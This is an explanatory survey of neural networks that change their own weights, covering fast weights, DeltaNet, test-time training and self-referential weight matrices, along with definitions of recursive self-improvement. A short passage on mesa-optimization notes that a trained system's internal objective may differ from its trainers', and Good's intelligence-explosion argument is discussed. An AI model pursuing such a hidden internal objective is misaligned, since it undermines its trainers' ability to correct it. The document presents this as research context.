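# Neural networks that modify or generate their own weights

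## Weights, learning loops and what would count as open-ended self-improvement

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights (also called parameters), a large collection of numbers. For almost every network in use, people write the procedure that sets the weights, run it at great expense, and then keep the weights fixed. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built networks that do part of this work. Some change their own connections while they process an input. Others output the weights of a second network, or compute the updates that train it. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Since 2025, several groups have had language models edit their own weights. All this work bears on the older question of whether a machine that can improve itself would keep doing so, with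 each version building a better one.

### Weights and gradient descent

A neural network stores its weights in grids called weight matrices. For example, a two-by-two matrix with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) takes in two numbers and produces one output per row. Each row multiplies each input by the weight in its column and adds up the results. For the input (1, 2), the top row gives 2×1 + (−1)×2 = 0 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 3×2 = 6. A large language model does the same arithmetic with matrices thousands of numbers wide. It stacks them in layers with a simple nonlinear function between layers, because otherwise the whole stack would be equivalent to a single matrix.

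Training needs a measure of error, called a loss. Suppose the right answer for (1, 2) is (1, 5). Both outputs miss by one, so squaring the misses and adding them gives a loss of 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope for a weight is twice its row's error times the input it multiplies, which gives (−2, −4) for the top row and (2, 4) for the bottom row. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.05, the rows become (2.1, −0.8) and (−0.1, 2.8). The same input now produces (0.5, 5.5), and the loss falls from 2 to 0.5. Training a large model repeats this step many times on new examples, usually with a refinement such as Adam, a hand-written rule that adjusts the step for each weight separately.

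The same numbers show one reason developers usually stop changing the weights once they release a model. Before the step, the input (1, 0) produced (2, 0). Afterwards it produces (2.1, −0.1), so if (2, 0) was correct, learning one answer has made another slightly wrong. Over many updates such damage can wipe out old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SoftModel* (2026) describes it as the central obstacle to models that keep learning after deployment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a procedural reason. A released model gathers a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all refer to one exact set of weights and no longer apply if the weights change.

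An operator can get a frozen model to use a new fact by putting it in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses this as the baseline for the harder alternative of training 20 facts into the weights one after another, and tests whether the model can still use the earlier ones.

### Inner and outer loops

A person chose the learning rate of 0.05, and the choice matters a good deal. At 0.3 the step overshoots, so both errors double and change sign, and the loss rises from 2 to 8. At 0.1 both errors fall to zero in a single step. A second procedure could try all three rates and keep the best. The learning that a system does on one task is the inner loop, and the process that shapes how the inner loop learns is the outer loop. Meta-learning means training a system in this way so that it becomes better at learning new tasks. Besides setting the learning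 rate, the outer loop can search for starting weights from which a network learns quickly, or train a learned optimizer, a network that computes the weight updates in place of a rule like Adam.

An outer loop can also select a setting that works well on the examples used in the search but badly on others. The learning rate of 0.1 was perfect for the input (1, 2), but on an input twice as large, (2, 4), each error triples and the loss grows ninefold. Researchers therefore judge a system on held-out problems, which neither the system nor the procedure that selects its changes has used.

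Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of self-improving systems, separate the layers in a way that fits this small example. The weights belong to the policy, which does the task. The learning rate belongs to what they call the inductive bias, the choices that govern how the policy learns. "Try three rates and keep the best" is the bias update function, the procedure that revises those choices. In ordinary machine learning, a person sets the bias and the system doesn't change it. Meta-learning revises the bias automatically, as does automated machine learning, in which a program searches over algorithms and settings. In their standard forms, however, neither changes the procedure that revises the bias. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that also revise that procedure and use the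 revised version in later rounds. By their account, a learned optimizer is part of the bias and its outer training procedure is the update function, so training the optimizer once falls short of the definition.

### Checkpoints and low-rank adapters

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. Checkpoints let researchers undo a bad change, compare old and new versions, and train one network on the saved weights of others.

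Much recent work stores only the change to a model's weights, partly because copies of large models take up a lot of room. Most of this work uses low-rank adapters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. The training step above made a low-rank change, adding (0.1, 0.2) to the top row of the weights and (−0.1, −0.2) to the bottom row. That grid is the product of a column, (0.1, −0.1), and a row, (1, 2). A change built from one column and one row has rank 1, and a change built from eight such pairs has rank at most 8. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the useful changes in adapting a trained model to a new task have low rank, even though the weight matrices themselves do not. They keep the original matrix W₀ frozen and compute with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, and they train only B and A. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

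A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, rank times the sum of input and output widths. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in each layer. Adding BA to the original weights installs the adapter without slowing the model, and subtracting it restores the old model. In their tests on standard language-understanding tasks, adapters about matched full retraining. On RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, adapters averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for full retraining. A rank-8 adapter cannot express every possible change to the matrix, but another network can produce 65,536 numbers much more easily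 than 16.8 million.

Systems that set some of their own weights differ in what computes the new values, when this happens and how long the changes last. The table distinguishes slow weights, which stay frozen after training, from fast weights, which change while the network processes an input.

| Kind of system | What writes the weights | When | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | A fixed rule, such as gradient descent | Before release | Yes, as a checkpoint |
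| Fast-weight and self-referential networks | The network itself | While it processes an input | Usually only until the input sequence ends |
| Hypernetwork | Another network, whose output is the weights | Whenever someone runs it | Only if someone saves the output |
| Learned optimizer | Another network, one update at a time | During training | Yes, in the network it trains |
| Self-editing language model | The model proposes a change or the data for one; fixed code applies it | Between tasks or training rounds | Yes, if the change passes the acceptance test |

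A self-referential network is one that can change all of its own weights, including those that produce the changes. An acceptance test determines whether a proposed self-change is kept.

### The test

None of the rows in the table shows whether a system improves itself in the sense that matters in the long run. That depends on which parts the system can change, whether its gains hold on held-out problems, and whether the improved system produces the next improvement better than the old one would have. People often claim this last condition, called compounding, on the basis of irrelevant evidence.

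Suppose, hypothetically, that a system scores 50 on held-out problems and produces a successor that scores 60, which in turn produces a version that scores 70. The rising scores don't show that the successor is better at improving systems, because the original might have done just as well in the second round. To check, researchers can give the original improver and the improved one the same starting point (the version that scored 60) and the same budget. If both reach 70, the gains accumulate without compounding. Pu and colleagues ask for this controlled comparison against the unchanged improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes similar distinctions for robots, between a system that acts better, a procedure that teaches better and an improver that improves itself. It adds a control that removes the repair knowledge an improver has acquired but leaves the improver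 in place, to see how much of the gain came from that knowledge.

The equal budget is essential, because a system can improve its score just by spending more computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), from Google DeepMind, builds this into its definition of recursive gain. The gain is positive when a system helps to build a successor that can make the next step of similar size with less work than its producer would need, or a bigger step with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. Evidence from work on the software around language models, where experiments take fewer resources than experiments on weights, suggests that this standard is hard to meet. *Dalek* (2026) reports a finding by Wang and colleagues that, with matched budgets, automatically rewriting that software does not consistently beat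 giving the model more computation on each problem, and carries over poorly to held-out problems. It also describes STOP, an improver program that receives its own code as input and whose mean performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

Some fixed parts are harmless, and a system with none would be impossible to judge. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that revises how it changes its rule for selecting training data. This meets their definition even though the task, acceptance criteria, optimizer and budget stay the same. If the acceptance test can also change, a rising score may mean only that the scoring has become easier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, which describes nearly all the papers it covers.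 It defines open-ended self-improvement as also changing the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside anchor. Without such an anchor, nobody could tell progress from drift, though the definition is a reasonable description of the ambition. Experimenters can solve this by holding a measure outside the system, which does not restrict what the system may change inside. From here on, open-ended self-improvement means compounding that continues over many rounds on such held-out measures with no visible ceiling.

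### Good's machine and Hughes's observer

The idea that self-improvement could compound goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that Good gave no formal or algorithmic framework for his idea. One of those colleagues is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who originated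 several of the networks in the table.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "explosion". Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next improvement may be smaller or take more work. Comparing the old improver with the new one is a way to measure this, one round at a time, but this test is narrower than Good's argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that his argument concerns a feedback process in technology, which could run through many machines and the people working with them and need not involve a single program rewriting itself. A network that fails the test on its own weights might still help engineers build its successor. Fast progress in the field as a whole does not prove compounding either. Sunehag notes that progress can speed up in calendar time because more people and computers join in, even while each comparable advance takes more work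 than the last.

Good's argument also leaves out what it would mean for improvement to have no end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a series of outputs, called artifacts, and keeps a model that predicts later ones from those seen so far. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later artifact T′ is harder to predict, meaning that the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) exceeds that of ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always lowers the expected error, so that for any t′ between t and T, the expected value of ℓ(t′, T) is lower than that of ℓ(t, T). A system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

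Television static shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the random noise, nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, there is always something new, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed dataset fail the novelty requirement, because an observer who can model the dataset will eventually have nothing left to learn, though they grant that periodic retraining on new data complicates this conclusion.

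Their definition considers only what a system produces, not how, so a system can meet the definition and fail the test, or the reverse. They count AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, as open-ended within its game because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from. But its human-written learning procedure never changed. Conversely, a system's improvements might compound for several rounds on a fixed exam, then stop once it answers every question correctly.

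The definition does contribute the time horizon, which the test needs. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition only up to some point in time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because of limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. A three-round experiment can therefore show that no ceiling appeared in those three rounds, but a claim about the hundredth round needs further argument.

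## Fast weights: networks whose connections change while they run

In an ordinary network, only the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, change with each input. A fast-weight network also changes some of its weights as it processes an input, so its connections can store information from earlier in that input. The idea came from theories of the brain. Machine-learning researchers revived it around 2021, and some open language models now use it.

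### From brain theory to a network that programs another

In the standard account of the brain, active nerve cells stand for features of the world, but nothing expresses relations between those features, such as belonging to the same object. To fill this gap, von der Malsburg proposed in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981) that synapses, the connections between cells, switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, depending on correlations in the timing of signals. A synapse could then link two features briefly.

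Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection in a network a slow weight, which held long-term knowledge, and a fast weight, which changed more readily and decayed towards zero. The strength of the connection was the sum of the two. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of binary patterns, then on five new pairs, which interfered with the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, the other old pairs at first improved almost as much, even when they rehearsed just 10 of the 100. Each pair depended on many connections, so rehearsing a few pairs pushed all the weights back towards their earlier values. The fast weights could hold that correction temporarily, and once they decayed, the network would recall the five new pairs again.

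The same gradient descent set both kinds of weight in this network, at different speeds, and the network did not learn when to change a fast weight or by how much. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, trained a second, slow network to do this. At each step, the fast network computes its output with its current weights, and then the slow network, which also receives input, outputs changes to those weights. Every operation is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope gradient descent can follow, so training can trace an error in the fast network's output back through the earlier weight changes to the slow weights that caused them.

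The simplest design gives the slow network one output for each fast weight. To control a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the slow network would need a million outputs. Schmidhuber's alternative needs 2,000, one for each sending unit and one for each receiving unit, and multiplies the outputs for two units to get the change in the connection between them.

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, tested both designs on two tasks. In the first, the output had to switch on when event B occurred for the first time since the last event A, however long the gap. The design with one output per weight learned this within 300 time steps and the product design within 800. The second task was to remember where a car was parked. The fast network had one input, meaning "where is my car?", and one output for each of three parking slots. The slow network received a brief signal when the car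 entered a slot, along with random distractions. Using one output per weight, it learned within 6,000 steps to strengthen the connection from the question to the right slot. Both fast networks had only three weights, so the experiments showed that the method worked but gave little evidence of whether it would work in larger networks. A 1992 follow-up paper, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, explains that fast weights are attractive because a single weight, instead of a whole unit, may be enough to store information over time. Most networks have far more weights than units.

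### Writing and reading with outer products

Modern fast-weight layers use the product design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token reaches a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. The slow weights turn this vector into three others. The key is a label to store something under, the value is the thing to store, and the query is a label to look up. The fast weights W start at zero, and each token adds an outer product:

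W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t ⊗ k_t

The outer product v ⊗ k is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is v_i × k_j. It is the same column-times-row construction as a rank-1 adapter, except that the network computes it afresh for each token. To read, the layer multiplies the fast weights by the query q. Multiplying one outer product by q gives v(k·q), where k·q is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. After t writes the read is therefore

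W_t q = v_1(k_1·q) + v_2(k_2·q) + … + v_t(k_t·q)

A read returns the sum of all stored values, each scaled by how well its key matches the query. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value, because that value is scaled by 1 and the others by 0.

When keys are not at right angles, reading one stored value also returns part of the others, which researchers call interference. For example, if each key has two numbers and each value has one, the fast weights are a single row of two numbers. Let key A be (1, 0) and key B be (0.6, 0.8). Storing 2 under A gives the weights (2, 0). Storing 5 under B adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which gives (5, 4). Reading A now returns 5 instead of 2, and reading B returns 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 instead of 5. Each read includes 0.6 times the other value because the dot product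 of A and B is 0.6.

Interference limits capacity because keys of 64 numbers have room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, tested this by training small models to store a series of random key-value pairs and return one of them on request. With keys of 64 numbers, errors began to build up at about 60 pairs. When functions expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers, errors began to build up at close to that many pairs.

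### The delta rule

Plain addition takes no account of what the memory already holds. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first reads what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β(v_t − W_{t−1}k_t) ⊗ k_t

The number β sets how strongly the rule writes. In the example, the weights after storing 2 under A are (2, 0), and reading B from them returns 1.2. The right answer is 5, so the error is 3.8. With β at 1, the rule adds 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04), and the weights become (4.28, 3.04). Reading B now returns 5. Reading A returns 4.28, which is closer to 2 than the result of plain addition but still more than double the right answer.

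The weights (2, 4.75) would be correct for both A and B, returning 2 and 5 respectively. Repeatedly applying the delta rule to A and then B would approach these weights, since each further round leaves only 36 percent of the error in A. A network that reads a text once cannot repeat its writes this way, so the delta rule favours recent writes at the expense of older ones with overlapping keys.

That preference helps when the facts change. If the value under A changes from 2 to 7, plain addition returns 9, while the delta rule returns 7. Schlag and colleagues tested this with sequences of 40 pairs that used only 20 different keys, so values often went out of date, and asked for each key's latest value. Plain addition failed the task, and their version of the delta rule beat every other rule they tried.

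### Why attention without the softmax is a fast-weight system

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, seems at first to work quite differently. Its attention layers also compute keys, values and queries, but they keep every key and value in a growing list. For each new token, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every key so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. If K is the matrix with the keys as columns and V the matrix with the values as columns, the output is

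y = V softmax(Kᵀq)

Here Kᵀq is the list of scores. Without the softmax, the output is V(Kᵀq), which equals (VKᵀ)q because matrix products can be regrouped. VKᵀ is the sum of the outer products v ⊗ k over all tokens so far, which is the fast-weight matrix W. The layer can therefore discard the stored keys and values, add one outer product to W per token, and get the same output. In the example, the query B scores 0.6 against A and 1 against itself, so attention without softmax returns 0.6 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 6.2, the same as the fast weights.

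Others had derived parts of this equivalence before Schlag and colleagues drew attention to it. Linear transformers, which already existed as a way to save computation, replace the softmax with a function that transforms keys and queries separately. The same regrouping turns them into fast-weight systems. The original versions also divide the output by a running total, but later work found this unnecessary, according to Irie and Gershman's (2025) tutorial for neuroscientists, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

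Fast weights can save a lot of computation and memory on long sequences. Full attention over 100,000 tokens compares each query with every key up to that point, which takes about 5 billion comparisons. A fast-weight layer does a fixed amount of work per token, so processing 100,000 tokens takes ten times as much work as processing 10,000, compared with a hundred times as much for full attention. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, full attention stores 12.8 million numbers for the 100,000 tokens, while the fast-weight matrix stays at 4,096.

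The softmax is worth the extra computing resources because it picks out the right entry. Its exponentials magnify differences between scores, and a network can learn keys and queries large enough to make those differences decisive. If larger keys and queries multiply every score in the example by ten, the query B has scores of 6 and 10. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.018 and 0.982, and the output is 4.95, close to the correct 5. In Schlag and colleagues' capacity test, standard attention with the same 64-number keys had difficulty only beyond 500 pairs. Irie and Gershman point out that a list without the softmax is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size, even if the list grows forever.

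### DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet

DeltaNet is a transformer that replaces attention with a fast-weight layer using the delta rule. The slow weights produce the key, value, query and write strength β, so the network learns when and how strongly to overwrite its memory. Schlag and colleagues tested it on long Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With about 90 million slow weights, a standard transformer reached 29.6, a linear transformer with plain additive updates 33.0, and DeltaNet 31.5.

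The delta rule made a much larger difference when the models processed text continuously and carried the fast weights over from one stretch to the next. The perplexity of the plain linear transformer rose above 260, while DeltaNet reached 29.4. DeltaNet's memory held only about 131,000 numbers, in 16 layers of 8 matrices, each 32 by 32. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a window of earlier text, did better with 25.5, but its memory was 48 times as large. When that memory was cut to DeltaNet's size, Transformer-XL's perplexity rose to 65.5.

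Training was difficult at first because each delta write depends on the one before, whereas full attention processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Saving every intermediate version of the fast weights for gradient descent would also exhaust a graphics processor's memory. Fast-weight models therefore divide the text into chunks, compute within each chunk in parallel and pass the fast weights to the next. According to Irie and Gershman, Yang and colleagues developed a parallel training method for DeltaNet in 2024.

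The delta rule only changes what the memory returns for the current key and others that overlap with it. Some linear models instead shrink the whole memory at every token. RetNet uses a constant factor, while Mamba2 and Gated Linear Attention compute it from the input. Gated DeltaNet combines this with the delta rule. It multiplies the old weights by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which the slow weights choose for each token, and then corrects what remains:

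W_t = λW_{t−1} + η(v_t − λW_{t−1}k_t) ⊗ k_t

Here η is the write strength. A value of λ near 0 clears the memory in one step, which could be useful when a new document begins. The table applies each rule to the example, using a write strength of 1 and keeping half of the old weights where a rule has decay.

| Rule | Weights after both writes | Read of A (stored 2) | Read of B (stored 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
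| Plain addition | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| Addition with decay (RetNet) | (4, 4) | 4 | 5.6 |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | (4.28, 3.04) | 4.28 | 5 |
| Delta rule with decay (Gated DeltaNet) | (3.64, 3.52) | 3.64 | 5 |
| Best possible weights | (2, 4.75) | 2 | 5 |

Decay helps here because it weakens an old value that the new write was going to distort anyway. If A never came up again, nothing would be lost, but if it were needed later, half of it would already be gone. The same trade-off appears in practice. Irie and Gershman report that Gated DeltaNet beats DeltaNet on language modelling, but that decay did harm on some game-playing tasks in their own unpublished experiments. They recommend trying both.

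Some released models now use Gated DeltaNet. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open language models. They report that all four, which range from 2 billion to 27 billion slow weights, mix Gated DeltaNet layers with full-attention layers. This looks like a sensible compromise, because the fast-weight layers limit the computing resources needed for long inputs, while the full-attention layers can still retrieve a particular earlier token.

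### Test-time training, Titans and nested learning

The delta rule is also gradient descent, with half the squared miss, ½(v − Wk)², as the loss. The slope of this loss with respect to the weights is −(v − Wk)k, so a step downhill with learning rate β adds β(v − Wk)k to the weights, which is the delta rule. Plain addition is a gradient step too, taken on all the pairs at once from weights of zero. In the example, that step adds 2 × (1, 0) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (5, 4).

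A fast-weight layer has a built-in inner loop, in which the fast weights learn to map keys to values while the network reads. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues, who chose the slow weights of a plain fast-weight layer so that reading a series of worked examples carries out a step of gradient descent on them. The layer can then answer a new question as a linear model trained on those examples would. The construction proves that a network can learn this way while reading its input, but it doesn't show whether trained language models do.

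Test-time training layers make the inner loop explicit. "Test time" means the period of use after training. The designer picks a small inner model and a loss, and the layer updates the inner model's weights by gradient steps on that loss as the input arrives. These weights are the layer's memory. The input provides the targets, so no one needs to supply correct answers. If the inner model is a single matrix, the loss is squared error and the layer takes one step per token, the update is again the delta rule. An inner model with several layers can store relationships that no single matrix can express, but it needs more computation per token.

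A layer can also try to solve its inner problem outright. Irie and Gershman cite MesaNet as a model that sets a local objective and finds its optimum with an explicit optimizer. In the example, the optimum is (2, 4.75), the last row of the table. A layer can recover it from the plain sum (5, 4) if it also keeps the sum of the outer products of each key with itself, a matrix that records how the keys overlap. Here that matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Solving for the row of weights that gives (5, 4) when multiplied by this matrix yields (2, 4.75), and both reads are exact. This removes the interference between A and B but doesn't raise the capacity. Two pairs are enough to fix both weights, so a third pair either happens to fit or spoils the others.

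Irie and Gershman connect these designs to mesa-optimization, the AI safety term for when a trained system itself optimizes for something. Its internal objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one its trainers used. The formula for a fast-weight layer shows the form of the inner loss, but the slow weights determine the keys and values that go into it. An observer can therefore know that a layer minimizes the squared error and still know little about what it is storing.

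Titans, an architecture that Google Research published in December 2024, sets aside part of the model for this kind of learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a small long-term memory module that runs beside a larger, frozen core model and updates its own weights in real time when something surprising happens. The delta rule shows why surprise is a useful trigger. If the memory already returns the right value, the miss is zero and the weights don't change, whereas a miss of 3.8 changes them a lot. Titans therefore uses its limited memory for what it failed to predict, without keeping the whole text in a list.

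Nested learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to more than two speeds. It treats a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own pace, rather than as one fast part and one frozen part. The publication Transformer describes the approach as explicitly inspired by the brain and reports that AI researchers hailed it and Titans as precursors of continual learning, the ability to go on adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones. That praise doesn't show that a deployed model can keep learning this way for months. The results from Schlag and colleagues support a more modest claim, that a fixed-size memory holds up over long inputs but falls behind full attention when it must recall many separate items.

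### What adapts and what stays fixed

Fast weights can learn new categories from a few examples within a single input. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, showed DeltaNet a stream of images from five unfamiliar classes at a time and gave the correct label for each image only after the model had guessed. On handwritten characters, DeltaNet got 39.1 percent of the first examples of each class right, 91.2 percent of the second and 96.8 percent of the tenth. The stream then switched to photographs. Accuracy started at 20.8 percent, about chance level for five classes, and rose to 54.8 percent by the tenth example. The slow weights stayed the same throughout, so all of this learning took place in the fast weights.

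In terms of Pu and colleagues' layers, described in the previous section, these networks improve their policy as the input goes on but not their inductive bias. The fast weights belong to the policy. The slow weights belong to the inductive bias because they decide what counts as a key, what to store under it and how firmly to write. Gradient descent set the slow weights before the model's release, using a procedure that people wrote, and they stay the same for every task. Learning the characters therefore didn't give DeltaNet a better method for learning the photographs. Irie and Gershman compare training the slow weights to evolution and the changes in the fast weights to learning during a lifetime. Irie and colleagues built a matrix that rewrites all of itself, including the part that produces the changes.

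Still, "frozen" can overstate the restriction. In a network with several layers, the fast weights in the lower layers affect what reaches the higher ones, so the keys, values and write strengths there depend on everything the model has read so far. A network can also learn within an input without fast weights. McCulloch and Pitts suggested in 1943 that loops of activity could stand in for connections that change. Irie and Gershman recount that in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from step to step, to learn regression problems while its weights stayed fixed. In principle, a network with frozen slow weights could therefore get better at learning as it reads. But its memory has a fixed size, and its training rewarded only the kinds of learning that the training examples called for.

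Developers usually reset the fast weights to zero before each new input, so the model loses whatever it learned from the previous document or conversation. Resetting is optional. Bergner never reset his networks between episodes, and Schlag and colleagues carried the memory across stretches of text. But there are good reasons to reset a model that serves the public. Transformer warns that if a model updated its weights after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. A memory shared between conversations could also carry private details from one user to another.

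Keeping the fast weights would not remove the limit on their size either. The DeltaNet that read continuous text had about 90 million slow weights and 131,000 fast ones, or roughly one fast weight for every 690 slow ones. In a memory that small, new writes eventually overlap with old ones, and the delta rule then shifts the stored value toward the new one.

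## Networks whose weight matrix rewrites itself

In a DeltaNet, the slow weights determine what the network writes into its memory, and they never change after training. In 2021, Irie and colleagues tried adding another network to rewrite them, in a design called the DeltaDelta Net, but the added network had fixed weights of its own. They point out that such a hierarchy has no end, because the network at the top always stays fixed. A self-referential network avoids the hierarchy by using one set of weights both to do the task and to compute changes to all of those weights. In principle, it can change how it learns and how it makes those changes.

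### Reading and writing weights by address

*A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that can read and change all of its own weights. Each connection has a binary address. In a network with 1,000 connections, ten bits are enough, so ten outputs, the analysing units, give the address of a weight to read, and the value of that weight arrives at a special input one step later. Another ten outputs, the modifying units, give the address of a weight to change, and one more output, Δ, gives the size of the change. Further inputs carry the network's errors on the previous step.

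The rules for reading and writing are

val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖²) w(t), summed over all weights w

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) g(‖mod(t) − adr(w)‖²)

The double bars denote the distance between the address the network specifies and a weight's actual address. The function g is 1 at distance zero and drops quickly to about 0. Suppose the weight at address 101 is 0.7. Setting the analysing units to (1, 0, 1) returns 0.7. Setting the modifying units to (1, 0, 1), with Δ at −0.2, lowers that weight to 0.5 and leaves the others almost unchanged. The connections that feed the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change the weights that determine which weights it changes.

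An exact lookup would be simpler than g, but it has no slope, and Schmidhuber needed one to find good starting weights by gradient descent. His procedure adjusts the starting weights after each training sequence. During the sequence, only the network changes its weights. The procedure has to track how every current weight depends on every starting weight, which for 1,000 connections means updating a million slopes at every time step. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this takes a lot of computation. He also expected many local minima, settings where every small adjustment makes the loss worse although better settings exist elsewhere.

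Schmidhuber argued that, with enough time and storage, the network could compute any computable rule that turns weights and errors into weight changes. Even if some setting of the weights can do this, gradient descent might never find it. He called the design a thought experiment and ran no tests. Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, presented the same design and left experiments for future work.

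### One matrix that supplies its own updates

The 1993 network changes about one weight at a time. Irie and colleagues replaced the addresses with keys and values, so that each step changes a whole matrix by an outer product, as in a DeltaNet. Their self-referential layer has a single weight matrix W and processes each input x in four steps:

y_t, k_t, q_t, β_t = W_{t−1} φ(x_t)

v̄_t = W_{t−1} φ(k_t)

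v_t = W_{t−1} φ(q_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} + σ(β_t)(v_t − v̄_t) ⊗ φ(k_t)

The first line multiplies the input by the matrix and splits the result into an output y, a key k, a query q and a number β. The next two lines compute what the matrix returns for the key and for the query. The last line applies the delta rule, so that the key will in future return something closer to what the query returns now. The function φ keeps the updates stable by making a vector's entries positive with a sum of 1, and σ maps β to a write strength between 0 and 1. The matrix itself supplies the new value, whereas in a DeltaNet fixed slow weights supply it. The last line also changes the rows that produce k, q and β, since they are part of W.

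The weight matrix of a layer with two inputs and one output has one row for the output, two each for the key and the query, and one for β. The table shows one update of such a layer for the input (1, 0), leaving out φ. This input selects the first column, so the output is 2, the key is (1, 0), the query is (0, 1) and β is 0, which σ turns into a write strength of 0.5. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the first column and multiplying it by the query gives the second, so the update moves the first column halfway towards the second.

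| Row of the matrix | First column before | Second column | First column after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Key, first entry | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Key, second entry | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Query, first entry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, second entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the input (1, 0) arrives again after this one update, the output is 4 instead of 2. The update also changes the layer's next write, which uses the key (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0) and a strength of 0.73 instead of 0.5. The layers that Irie and colleagues tested work the same way, except that they produce four write strengths, one for each kind of row.

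Gradient descent still trained the starting matrix W₀ and the rest of each network, including the image-processing layers. The layer can rewrite all of its own weights, but in the experiments the other weights in each network stayed fixed after training. Irie and colleagues say their layer could in principle replace any weight matrix, though the image-processing layers would need custom code.

### Tests on images and games

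The first experiments used few-shot classification, in which a network sees a few labelled images from unfamiliar classes and then labels another image from those classes. With one example from each of five classes of photographs, the self-referential network and DeltaNet both got 47.0 percent right. MAML, a method that trains starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent learns quickly, reached 48.7 percent. HyperTransformer, in which one network writes the weights of another, reached 53.8 percent. With five examples per class, the self-referential network scored 61.4 percent and DeltaNet 62.7 percent. On handwritten characters, with one example per class, the self-referential network scored 97.4 percent and DeltaNet 97.2 percent.

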